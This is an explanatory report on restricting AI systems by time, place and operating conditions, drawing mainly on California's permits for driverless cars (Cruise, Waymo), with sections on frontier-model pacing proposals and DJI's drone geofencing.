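# Restricting AI systems by time, place and context

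## What is a scoped restriction on an AI system?

A scoped restriction is a rule that permits an AI system to operate only within stated limits on place, time, operating conditions, users, functions or scale. The main alternative in policy debates is a blanket pause, which halts the development or use of a whole class of systems, regardless of user or purpose.

In June 2022, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger carriers in the state, allowed the company Cruise to carry paying passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. The CPUC's *Resolution TL-19137* (2022) limited the service to selected San Francisco streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at no more than 30 miles per hour, and never in heavy rain or fog. Under these scoped restrictions, the same car with the same software could legally pick up a paying passenger at 11 p.m. but not at noon.

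### The permitted set

Any situation in which an AI system might run can be described by a list *x* of six values: the place, the time, the surrounding conditions, the user, the function and the scale of the whole operation. A scoped restriction defines a set *P* of permitted lists, and the system may run only while the list *x* for its present situation is in *P*. Cruise's permit limited the place to certain streets, the time to night hours, and the conditions by speed and weather. The CPUC also limited the function by not letting Cruise put passengers from different parties in the same car.

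Scale differs from the other restrictions because a car can determine which street it is on and what time it is, but not how many other cars in its fleet are out that night. A description of scale can also easily be mistaken for a limit. Cruise applied to run up to 30 cars, but that number was not a hard cap. Officials from San Francisco, Sacramento, Oakland and Los Angeles asked for a fresh review before the fleet grew beyond it. The CPUC answered that a change of scale might require a review, but that adding cars did not automatically require one. A change to the hours, area, road type, speed or weather always did.

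The values can also depend on one another. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization on describing where automated cars can work, has the example of a car that may travel at 70 km/h in dry weather and only 40 km/h in rain. With *r* for rainfall and *v* for speed, the permitted set is

*P* = {(*r*, *v*): *r* = 0 and *v* ≤ 70, or *r* > 0 and *v* ≤ 40}.

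Under the ISO standard, listing a broad category includes everything beneath it, so a maker whose car can cope only with light rain has to state the threshold (below 2.5 mm an hour, in ISO's example). Naming a zone likewise includes everything inside it, apart from explicit exceptions.

### What a rule needs besides its limits

In practice, a scoped restriction first requires a way to detect its boundary. ISO expects an automated car to compare the conditions around it with those in its specification, in near real time and early enough to act before it crosses the boundary. During trials, a safety operator or dispatcher may monitor the conditions instead. The boundary has to be something a person or sensor can measure, so a limit such as "heavy rain" needs a number attached to it. The *Order to Adopt* from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which decides whether driverless cars may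 use public roads, now requires a manufacturer to describe how its vehicle identifies weather bad enough to make it stop. Limits by place and hour are easier to detect because a satellite fix and a clock are usually enough, whereas no similar instrument exists for limits by purpose.

A scoped restriction also covers exit behaviour, meaning what the system does when it reaches or crosses the boundary. Rain can start in the middle of a trip, and 6 a.m. can arrive with a passenger on board. A car that simply switched off would be stranded in a traffic lane. ISO and SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable, stopped state that a vehicle should reach when it cannot or should not continue. Depending on the failure and the road, the car may stop in its current path, leave the active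 lanes first, or drive itself back to the depot. Who is responsible for reaching that state depends on the level of automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Level 3 the system prompts a person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds, while at Level 4 it must be able to reach the stopped state on its own. The taxonomy allows a car to operate briefly outside its design conditions during this manoeuvre, so a regulator who counted all time outside the boundary as a violation would penalise operators for cars that pull over properly.

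Someone also needs the authority to loosen or tighten the restriction. Under the California DMV's rules, a manufacturer must get approval before it adds new areas or road types, changes the days or hours of operation, or raises the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. The DMV can cut the fleet, the area or the hours, and can do so immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. It must lift the cut when it is satisfied that the manufacturer has dealt with the problem.

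The last requirement is a review or an end date. The CPUC's *Class P Charter-Party Permit* for Cruise was due to expire on 2 June 2024 unless the company successfully applied to renew it. The California DMV's deployment permits have no end date and last until the DMV suspends or revokes them or the manufacturer gives them up, although its *Final Statement of Reasons* keeps a two-year term for testing permits. When a permission lapses, the permitted set shrinks and the operator has to make the case for carrying on, whereas the lapse of a prohibition expands the permitted set and puts the burden on whoever still wants the limit. Both are commonly called "sunset clauses", which obscures this difference.

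### Three kinds of time limit

People use "time limit" to mean three different things. One is a set of recurring hours, such as a rule that lets Cruise's service run from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. every day until someone amends it.

A restriction can also apply for a single period with a set start and end. In California, a fire or police official can send autonomous vehicle manufacturers an emergency geofencing message (a geofence is a boundary on a digital map that makes a system warn, stop, slow down or turn back). Under the DMV's rules, the manufacturer then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The order lasts for as long as the official specifies, and the area then reopens without anyone having to make a further decision.

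The third kind is a delay before wider use. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants a law that would bar a markedly more capable AI model from helping to improve its successors for perhaps the first 60 to 90 days. The delay would start when the model is ready. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei would let a qualified agency extend the delay substantially. That discretion makes the proposal somewhat like a stage gate, where the next step depends on meeting a condition rather than reaching a date.

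Recurring hours keep a system away from the busiest or most dangerous part of each day for as long as the rule lasts. A one-off window responds to an outside event, such as a fire, and does not reflect on the system's quality. A delay gives people time to examine the system itself, but achieves little beyond postponement if they don't.

### The operational design domain

The standard engineering term for the conditions that a driverless car's system can handle is the operational design domain, or ODD. SAE International, an engineering body that writes vehicle standards, defines it as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or a feature of one, is "specifically designed to function". ISO's definition is nearly identical. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British Standards Institution, repeats the SAE definition and its note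 that the conditions include environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and may require certain traffic or road characteristics to be present or absent. Standardland's *ODD*, another glossary entry, gives the example of a vehicle that works only inside a defined area, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour.

The words "or a feature" matter because one car may have several ODDs. A motorway traffic-jam feature returns control to the driver when the traffic clears, and a parking feature in the same car works only in designated car parks. Only a Level 5 system, which by definition can drive everywhere, has an unlimited ODD.

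ISO distinguishes the ODD from two related concepts. The target operational domain is the set of conditions in the place where the car is meant to operate, and the current operational domain is the set of conditions around the car at a given moment. Problems arise when the target domain includes conditions outside the ODD, because the car will meet situations it was not designed for. ISO acknowledges that no practical ODD can cover everything that happens on a real street, so it calls for an objective boundary and a fallback manoeuvre. According to guidance from the University of York, developers who cannot show that the system is safe enough within the conditions they have defined may need to define narrower ones.

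An operational design domain (ODD) is the designer's statement of where a system works. Where the system may be used is a separate decision, which a regulator usually makes for public places. In California, the manufacturer declares the ODD and certifies that its vehicles cannot drive themselves outside it. The DMV then judges whether the operation poses an unreasonable risk, and for robotaxis the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides separately whether they may carry passengers. The ODD and the permit can contain the same limits. For example, Cruise's night hours appeared first in an ODD that the DMV approved and then in the CPUC's permit.

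*D* can change while *P* stays the same. If a software update lets a car cope with fog, *D* grows but *P* does not, because the California DMV must approve an amendment before a manufacturer can drop a restricted condition from its permit. A careful regulator will keep *P* inside *D* and may make it much smaller for reasons that don't belong in an engineering specification, such as congestion or the fair treatment of different neighbourhoods. There is no good reason to permit use where the designer never claimed the system would work.

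### When the permitted set is empty

In these terms, a blanket pause is the limiting case of a restriction. *P* is empty for every system in some class, so those systems cannot legally operate at any time, in any place or for any user.

California replaced a blanket exclusion of heavy autonomous vehicles with a scoped restriction. The state's rules used to exclude all autonomous vehicles over 10,000 pounds. On 28 April 2026, the technology-law site Inside Global Tech reports, the DMV finalised regulations that allow them to be tested and deployed for the first time. In general, these vehicles must keep to specified routes that are legal for their size and weight. They may use local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less only on a direct route between places such as depots and distribution centres. The earlier exclusion was total only within California, since a blanket pause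 extends only as far as the authority of whoever imposes it.

A pause is not a scoped restriction, even if it has an end date. During a six-month moratorium, the permitted set is empty every day, so a company in the class has nothing it may lawfully run. The end date only affects what is permitted afterwards. This distinction is easily lost in discussions of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their day. Fudan University's *Why Is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes a report that Anthropic published in June 2026 as a call for leading laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause their research and development. These are different requests, because a slowdown leaves some work permitted throughout, while a temporary pause permits none until it ends.

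Not every stoppage is a blanket pause. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Reveals Training Delay, Calls for AI Guardrails in New Essay*, reported that Anthropic announced at the end of November 2026 that it had delayed a training run. The delay applied to one run at one company, which continued its other research. A rule that permits a system only under conditions nobody can meet falls in a grey area. Formally it still allows some uses, but anyone subject to it will experience it as a pause.

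### Release, internal use and training

The activity a rule covers also matters. A developer first trains a model, then usually uses it internally, and later releases it to customers. Road permits cover deployment, which the California DMV defines as operation on public roads outside a testing programme. A company remains free to train its driving software in its own data centre at any hour.

Training and internal use of frontier models carry their own risks, because developers use existing models to build the next ones. A ban on release would not address those risks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing AI development rather than stopping or pausing it. Under his proposals, companies would have to complete a risk assessment each time they began training a new frontier model or deploying it internally, and the government could block internal training and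 use as well as commercial release. The waiting period of 60 to 90 days is narrower. It bars only one use of the model, improving the capabilities of future frontier models, and as worded it does not stop the developer from selling access to the model in the meantime.

Limits on training have to be defined differently from limits on use, because a model still in training has no location or customers for a rule to refer to. The obvious things to limit are the scale of training and the conditions under which it happens. Lifland, who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would prefer a full pause on AI research and development, but he also favours a cap on the computing power used for AI research. Amodei would block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

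The choice of activity can matter more than the length of the delay. Lifland's group estimates that a 60-to-90-day waiting period, in force from January 2027 and applied to every incremental improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. A 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted as an experiment, would delay it by about two weeks if it stayed in place throughout the period of rapid progress. Holding up a single training run for six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low an estimate. These are medians from the group's own model, with wide uncertainty, and they are not directly comparable because the waiting period applies to each new model while the training delay happens once. The direction still makes sense, because the developer's existing models can continue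 the research while a training run waits, whereas a waiting period keeps the best new model out of that work every time.

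## How do regulators limit where and when driverless cars run?

Regulators have more experience setting, widening and withdrawing limits on driverless cars than on frontier models. Much of that experience comes from California, which has let companies test and deploy cars with nobody at the wheel since 2018. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) rewrote its rules in April 2026, partly in response to problems during those years.

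### How a company gets a permit

A company first tests its cars with a safety driver, then without one, and can then apply to the DMV for a deployment permit. To charge fares, it also needs approval from the CPUC. The old rules required no minimum mileage before a company moved from one permit to the next, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing. The new rules, announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), require at least 50,000 miles in each testing phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The minimum for low-speed vehicles is 10,000 miles. Makers of heavy vehicles may drive up to 400,000 miles of each phase outside California.

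The company has to collect these miles throughout the domain in which it plans to operate, so it cannot qualify for a whole city by testing only in a quiet suburb. Test mileage can expose common faults, but these totals give a regulator almost no evidence about fatal crashes. Suppose a fault causes crashes at random, at an average rate of λ per mile. The probability of driving *n* miles without a crash is e^(−λ*n*), which falls to 5% when λ*n* is about 3. A company that drives 50,000 miles without a crash has therefore ruled out, with 95% confidence, only a crash rate above about one in 17,000 miles. After 500,000 miles without a crash, it has ruled out a rate above about one in 167,000. The United States has roughly one road death per 80 million miles.

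For rarer dangers, the California DMV relies on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The safety case has to cover component failures, the limits of a system that is working as designed, the machine-learning software, cybersecurity and day-to-day operations. The DMV acknowledges that no single standard covers all of automated driving, so it asks each company to explain which standards and methods it used, and to describe its evidence rather than submit all of it. The department may bring in outside experts to review the result. This flexibility means that two companies can get the same permit with arguments that are hard to compare.

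The application also states the operational design domain, as well as the conditions in which the car cannot work reliably and what it does when it meets them. The California DMV's rules require the company to notify local authorities of every public road its cars will use, the starting date, and the days and hours of operation, but give the authorities no power to refuse.

The CPUC then reviews a passenger safety plan, in which the company explains how it will help riders find the right car, reach a person during the trip and deal with someone hostile inside or outside the vehicle.

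### How the permitted area grows

A company that wants to run its driverless vehicles on more streets, for longer hours or in worse weather has to go back to the California DMV with an updated safety case and more test miles, 25,000 for a light vehicle and 250,000 for a heavy one. If the company carries paying passengers and the change affects its passenger safety plan, it also has to go back to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC).

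Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, has been through this sequence several times. In December 2022 it applied to the CPUC to carry paying passengers in San Francisco and part of San Mateo County, and it got approval in August 2023. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) gives the later dates below.

| Area added | DMV approval | CPUC approval | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
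| Parts of Los Angeles, more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 11 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 50 days |
| More of the Peninsula, including San José | 17 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 63 days |
| Further parts of Northern and Southern California | 21 November 2025 | 14 August 2026 | 266 days |

The last step was by far the largest. It covered the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California down to the Mexican border, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Waymo caused some of the delay by not applying to the CPUC until late January 2026. In May, CPUC staff asked Waymo for more detail on how it kept unaccompanied children out of its cars and protected riders during major disruptions.

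San Diego's public transit agency objected to this expansion. It feared that stalled cars would block its buses and trolley tracks, citing a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo cars stopped in the road because the traffic signals were out. It also wanted cities and counties to have a say in whether the service came to them. CPUC staff ruled both points out of scope because driving safety was a matter for the DMV and the commission had already declined to give cities a veto, which Waymo argued would create a patchwork of local rules.

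This division of labour leaves a city with little influence over a limit that affects its own streets. Complaints about blocked trolley tracks belong with the DMV, but the city's formal role in the DMV's process is to receive a notice. The CPUC accepts public protests, but when a company expands an existing service, the staff check only whether the new plan meets requirements the commission has already set. Anyone who objects to those requirements has to take part in a separate rulemaking.

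### Cruise

In June 2022, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) gave Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, the state's first permit for paid driverless rides. The permit covered a fleet of 30 cars, which could run only at night and not in heavy rain, fog or smoke, or in hail, sleet or snow. The permitted streets did not include the dense downtown core.

San Francisco's transport agencies had asked the CPUC to investigate further before deciding. They reported that Cruise cars stopped in traffic lanes to pick people up and drop them off, and complained that the service area left out neighbourhoods the city had designated as priorities for fair treatment. The CPUC answered that its rules did not require Cruise to serve particular areas. The complaint about stopping in traffic shows that restricting a car's hours and streets limits when and where it meets other people, but does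 not change how it behaves around them.

In August 2023 the CPUC approved paid service around the clock. Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews, frozen at intersections and been in a collision with a fire engine. The DMV got Cruise to halve its fleet, to no more than 50 cars by day and 150 by night. The reduction was voluntary because the DMV could formally only suspend or revoke a permit at the time, according to the California State Assembly paper.

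On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian, threw the person into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car struck the pedestrian, stopped, then moved again and dragged the person about 20 feet. Cruise later said that the car had been trying to pull over out of traffic, which is normally what a regulator wants a car to do after a collision. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, saying that the cars were dangerous and that Cruise had misrepresented the crash. According to claims recounted in the California State Assembly paper, Cruise showed officials a video of the crash but paused it before the dragging. Cruise never got its driverless permits back, and General Motors later stopped funding the service.

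### What the night-time limits taught, and what they missed

The 2022 permit had the benefit of keeping early failures away from rush hour and the city centre, but it was a poor source of evidence. Thirty cars running eight hours a night drive for at most 240 hours in total. At 10 miles an hour, the fleet would need about 90 years to cover the distance in which American traffic produces one death, on average. When the CPUC granted the permit, it said that so little passenger service had taken place that it was difficult to weigh the risks of driverless cars against their benefits.

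Running at night also made faults harder to notice. In January 2023 the San Francisco County Transportation Authority wrote to the CPUC about driverless cars that had stopped without warning in traffic lanes, for anywhere from a few minutes to hours. It thought the reported cases were only a fraction of the total, because most happened late at night, when few people were on the street to see them. The letter, quoted in the California State Assembly paper, also said that the reported failures clustered downtown, at intersections and on streets with public transit. A fault that only inconveniences the car's owner on an empty street at 3 a.m. can hold up an ambulance at 5 p.m., so the low number of faults reported at night was weak evidence for allowing round-the-clock service.

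State reporting rules made the gap worse. Companies had to tell the DMV each time a test car's self-driving mode was switched off because of a fault or for safety, but they did not have to do this for cars operating under a deployment permit. They also did not have to report deployed cars' crashes to the DMV, although they did so anyway and federal rules required similar reports. The DMV learned about stalled cars from social media and the news. Since April 2026 companies have had to report these stoppages, including how long each lasted, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several cars stopped at once.

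The 2022 permit lacked a useful stage gate. Each expansion was reviewed, but the CPUC set no level of performance that Cruise had to reach first, such as a maximum number of blocked lanes per thousand trips. The 2026 mileage rules are firmer in that a company cannot skip them, but they still measure experience rather than performance and leave the DMV to judge whether the results are good enough.

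The October crash exposed a different weakness. Its immediate cause was the car's response to an unusual collision, which limits on when and where it drove would not have corrected. The fleet cut had presumably made such a crash less likely, but every remaining car had the same fault. The withheld video was a problem of honesty, which affects every type of limit because regulators need to know what happened to adjust a permit sensibly.

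### The power to restrict part of a permit

Under the 2026 rules, the California DMV no longer needs a company's consent to cut its fleet, area or hours. It can also limit the types of road and the weather in which the cars run, and require a test driver or support staff in the vehicle. The DMV usually gives 30 days' written notice first. If it skips the notice because of an imminent hazard, the company may ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

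The DMV has already used this power against Waymo. On 5 November 2026 three of the company's cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order applies to driverless testing as well as to the deployment permit. Waymo may still test on freeways with a trained person at the wheel.

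Milder measures had already failed. Waymo cars entered construction zones in May, and the company paused freeway rides that month. In June it filed a recall report that described more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones, and it resumed the rides later in the year. A DMV spokesperson told KQED, for *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the November incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions.

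The DMV barred the cars from freeways even though the fault concerned construction zones and traffic control. This made sense because the cars had failed to recognise construction zones and so could not have obeyed a ban on entering them. Freeways are marked on the map. However, the order also stops every freeway trip on which nothing would have gone wrong.

Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident had caused no injuries or collisions, and called the episodes "largely isolated". It has also claimed 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers over its rider-only miles. Even if that figure is right, it is an average over all sorts of driving, so it cannot show that the cars are safe around road workers on a freeway.

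The company then suspended freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. California had no authority to demand this in other states, but its order affected four states because one company operated all the cars and chose to be cautious. Another company might have continued freeway rides outside California.

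To have the restriction lifted, Waymo must show that its system reliably detects construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has given no date for lifting it, and by early December 2026 there was no report that it had done so.

### Emergency geofencing

A freeway ban can last for months, but a fire or a shooting calls for a restriction that lasts only a few hours. Since 1 July 2026, emergency officials in California have been able to impose one by sending a geofencing message to driverless-car companies. According to the California DMV, cars already inside the zone must leave and others may not enter. Companies whose cars break this rule may have their permits restricted or suspended.

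The two-minute limit applies only to sending the order to the fleet, and the rule sets no deadline for the cars to leave. The California DMV revised its draft definition after commenters objected that it went beyond Assembly Bill 1777, the state law behind the measure. A company has 30 business days to supply the necessary information after an official gives notice of wanting to send such messages, so a department that first gives notice on the day of a wildfire may be too late.

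A geofence is most useful for cars that are still outside the area, because a car that has already stalled across a fire station's driveway may be unable to leave. For such cases, the rules require companies to answer an emergency phone line within 30 seconds and to have staff who can immobilise the car, move it as directed or let a responder move it.

Press coverage up to early December 2026 does not appear to include any case of an official using a geofencing message, so there is no evidence yet about how quickly driverless cars leave an area. Complaints about driverless cars blocking emergency responders continued into July. ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) covered concerns among the city's first responders about blocked routes and slower response times. Moon's *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with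 first responders* (2026) reported that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that handles vehicle defects and recalls, said it had found a pattern of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. Both reports appeared within two weeks of the rule's start, which is too soon to call the rule a failure.

From 2028, a new California law will allow local penalties of up to $10,000 when a driverless car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes (IBTimes UK, *California Robotaxi Law 2028*, 2026). That is a long time to block an ambulance, especially since another rule gives the company only two minutes to send an order. In Congress, Representative Kevin Mullin has proposed national procedures for driverless cars that encounter emergency crews (Maxwell, *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*,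 2026).

### Austin's school buses

Texas law bars local bodies from regulating automated vehicles, so the school district in Austin could only ask Waymo to limit its hours. Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, and the district's bus cameras had recorded Waymo cars going past. In November 2025 the district asked Waymo not to operate from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., while children were getting on and off buses, until it had fixed the problem. Waymo refused, saying that its software updates had already made its cars better than human drivers in this situation.

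The request covered a morning window of 4 hours 10 minutes and an afternoon window of 4 hours, for a total of 8 hours 10 minutes each school day. That is about 24% of all the hours in a week with five school days, and about 17% of those in a year with 180. The share of Waymo's revenue at stake was probably larger, because the windows included both rush hours but not the middle of the night.

A smaller limit would have restricted service less, but it is difficult to draw one that works. On 12 January 2026, a driverless car passed a school bus that was loading students on an ordinary four-lane street with a 35 mph speed limit. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates transport accidents, describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Buses stop all over a city, so a geofence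 around school buildings could easily have missed this one. A moving boundary around each bus would need the buses to share their positions continuously with the company.

Better driving software alone might not have prevented that incident, which involved a wrong answer from a human assistant. At about 7:55 a.m., an empty Waymo car correctly stopped for the bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The district's time limit would have kept the car off the street at that hour, whatever the cause of the mistake. This is a strong argument for a temporary limit while the cause of a problem is still in doubt.

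Waymo's position also has some merit. Six vehicles passed that bus, and only one was Waymo's. If the district had got its way, some of Waymo's passengers would have travelled in cars with human drivers, who evidently pass school buses too. Whether children would have been safer depends on how many violations each kind of driver commits per bus encountered, and the number of violations alone doesn't give that rate.

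Federal investigators at NHTSA had opened a preliminary inquiry into the problem in October 2025, before the district made its request. Waymo told the agency that it had finished updating its cars on 17 November, and on 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 of them. A software recall need not take any car off the road, and this one formalised an update that Waymo said was already in place.

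On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the update was an adequate remedy and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo said the update was complete (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). The agency closed its earlier inquiry in favour of this one (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*) and has not yet reached a finding. Austin's schools have recorded 19 violations and Atlanta's six, while Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). The lack of citations is encouraging, but a violation leads to one only if someone notices it and acts on it. The NTSB opened its own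 investigation and had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary account in March.

### Texas and California

Texas has since moved somewhat closer to California's approach. According to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026), new state rules require driverless fleets to have a licence and an emergency plan, and give the state more oversight. The rules followed incidents in which robotaxis blocked first responders.

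Neither Texas nor California lets local governments make decisions about driverless cars, so a school district in California could not have ordered Waymo off the road either. But it could have taken its evidence to an agency with explicit power to cut a company's hours, whereas in Austin the decision about the school run was left to Waymo. The California DMV can also immediately suspend a permit for vehicles under an open federal recall of their driving system.

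## What happened when drones were kept out of areas by software?

In 2013, the Chinese manufacturer DJI began programming its drones to stay away from airports and other risky places. No law required this block, which was voluntary, like Waymo's hours in Austin. In January 2025, DJI replaced it in the United States with a warning that pilots can dismiss.

### How DJI's geofence worked

The drone found its position by satellite and compared it with a map of zones. If it was in or near a restricted area, the app warned the pilot and the drone would not take off or fly in, as Leswing (2015) explained in *Why Your Drone Can’t Fly Near Airports Anymore*. The drone itself enforced the limit, so the limit worked even when no police officer or air traffic controller knew the drone was there.

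Not every zone blocked a flight. Wallace, Kiernan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Small UAS Operations and National Airspace System Interference Using AeroScope*, described four tiers:

| Zone | Effect | How the pilot could go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Message only | Carry on flying |
| Enhanced warning | Message and a block | Override the block in the app |
| Authorization | Message and a block | Unlock with a verified DJI account |
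| Restricted | Flight prevented | Apply to DJI |

Users verified their accounts with a phone number and a credit card. This tier suited people with a legitimate reason to fly a drone there, such as an airline that wanted to inspect its own planes.

Around an airport, DJI banned flight completely within an inner circle and lowered the ceiling outside it. The ceiling began at 20 metres and rose at an angle of 15 degrees, so that at a distance of *d* metres beyond the circle the highest permitted altitude, in metres, was roughly

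*h* = 20 + *d* tan 15° ≈ 20 + 0.27*d*.

A pilot 300 metres outside the circle could fly at up to about 100 metres. The sloping limit ended a mile out.

Temporary zones were harder to run. In late 2015 DJI began to add the temporary flight restrictions that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, issues for events such as wildfires and stadium matches. For a wildfire, the fire agencies have to tell the FAA which area to restrict, the FAA has to publish the restriction, the drone maker has to add it to its map, and the drone has to receive the new map. If any of these steps failed, the software would not stop the drone from flying over the fire.

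### Did the block keep drones out?

Wallace and colleagues put a radio receiver on a roof in Tampa, Florida, for 19 days in February and March 2018. The receiver, which picked up only DJI drones, logged 258 usable detections of 77 drones. The researchers counted 93 possible violations of federal rules, including flights that were too high, too late in the day or inside controlled airspace. They concluded that geofencing deterred pilots only when it restricted the flight as well as warning of a hazard. AVweb reported that a 2018 study at Daytona Beach also found little deterrent effect from zones that only showed a message or that pilots could easily override.

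Both studies observed pilots without switching the geofence on or off. The strictest zones surrounded places such as runways and prisons, where many people would have hesitated to fly anyway, so some of the apparent effect may have come from the location rather than the software. Even so, the findings are some evidence against DJI's decision in 2025 to turn its restricted zones into "enhanced warning zones", which work much like the zones the studies had found ineffective.

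A former member of a counter-drone team wrote in Commercial UAV News that the block also gave police time to find pilots before take-off. The team had seen "dozens and dozens" of cases in which a pilot in protected airspace switched a drone off and on again, unable to work out why the motors wouldn't start. The writer added that pilots could always get into the zones with an unlocking code from DJI or a software or hardware hack.

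### Why DJI withdrew it

DJI made the change in Europe first. According to DJI (2025), it took effect in the UK, Belgium, Germany, France and some other European countries from January 2024 and in Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg that June, and was due in the rest of the EU in January 2025. The US update followed on 13 January. Pilots received it when they connected the app to the internet and accepted the new data.

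One of DJI's reasons for no longer blocking flights was that its airport zones sometimes differed from the FAA's, which confused pilots about where they could fly. DJI had drawn its zones from an international standard. The mismatch was a good reason to switch to the FAA's data, which DJI did, but the company could still have blocked flights inside the FAA's zones.

Delay was a more serious problem. Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, said in an interview summarised by DroneXL (2025) that about half of the urban area in the United States lies in controlled airspace. A roofing inspector there might get the FAA's approval at once and then have to wait for DJI's staff, who handled requests around the clock, to unlock the drone. Wayne Baker, who works with emergency services for the company, gave the example of a search for a missing autistic child in bad weather. DJI had no documented case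 of such a delay causing a death, but it is easy to see how one could. A narrower remedy would have been a standing exemption for fire and police departments and automatic unlocking for anyone with FAA approval.

DJI also argued on principle that responsibility lies with the pilot. Welsh compared the drone to a light aircraft: "Your Cessna does not prevent you from flying anywhere", according to PetaPixel's *DJI Says Getting Rid of No-Fly Zones Will Aid Emergency Services* (2025). The comparison is weaker in practice, because a Cessna pilot has had months of training in reading airspace, whereas someone who buys a small drone in a shop may not know that a restriction exists. Brendan Schulman, Welsh's predecessor as DJI's policy chief, raised this concern about less knowledgeable pilots and wrote that there was "substantial evidence" that geofencing had contributed to aviation safety, according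 to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025).

Finally, DJI said that no regulator had made geofencing mandatory in over a decade, and that regulators had chosen other tools, such as requiring American drones to broadcast their identity. DJI added that the European change had produced "no evidence of increased risk", but it gave no incident counts.

### The collision over Los Angeles

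On 9 January 2025, four days before the American change, a DJI drone hit a firefighting plane over the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. The pilot had launched it from the top of a parking structure in Santa Monica to look at the damage, flew it at least 2,500 metres towards the fire and lost sight of it. The collision made a hole about 3 by 6 inches in the plane's left wing. The Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025) records that the FAA had already prohibited drone flights near the fires.

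The damaged plane landed safely but was out of action for four days, and all other firefighting aircraft stopped work for 30 minutes.

The old geofence was still in place when the crash happened, although critics linked the crash to its withdrawal. The drone pilot's lawyers said that he had relied on the geofence and that it had failed, according to Courthouse News' *LA County man admits to flying drone over Palisades Fire* (2025). If they were right, the case shows a danger of automatic limits, because people may take the absence of a block as permission. A working geofence would still have been useful, since a drone that stopped at the edge of the fire zone would not have hit the plane.

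### Why the incident counts cannot settle the question

NBC San Diego's *Drone company's software will no longer stop flights over wildfires* reports that officials recorded 168 drone incursions over the Palisades and Eaton fires within a few days, all before DJI made the change. California's fire agency had counted 125 over wildfires from 2018 to 2024, or about 18 a year. One large fire beside a big city, with many people looking out for drones, can produce more reports than several ordinary years, so a simple count for 2025 would mostly reflect where the fires were.

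No published incident data appear to separate the effect of DJI's change from other influences on the number of incidents. The most detailed recent American study is ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), which the FAA paid for and Wallace also led. It warns about the removal of geofencing, but its flight data run from November 2023 to November 2024, before DJI made the change in the United States.

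Reports from pilots of crewed aircraft would not help much either. The researchers found only 28 drone sightings in about ten years around the three airports they examined most closely, although their sensors detected more than a thousand drone flights there in one year. With so few reports, illegal flights could double without being noticed.

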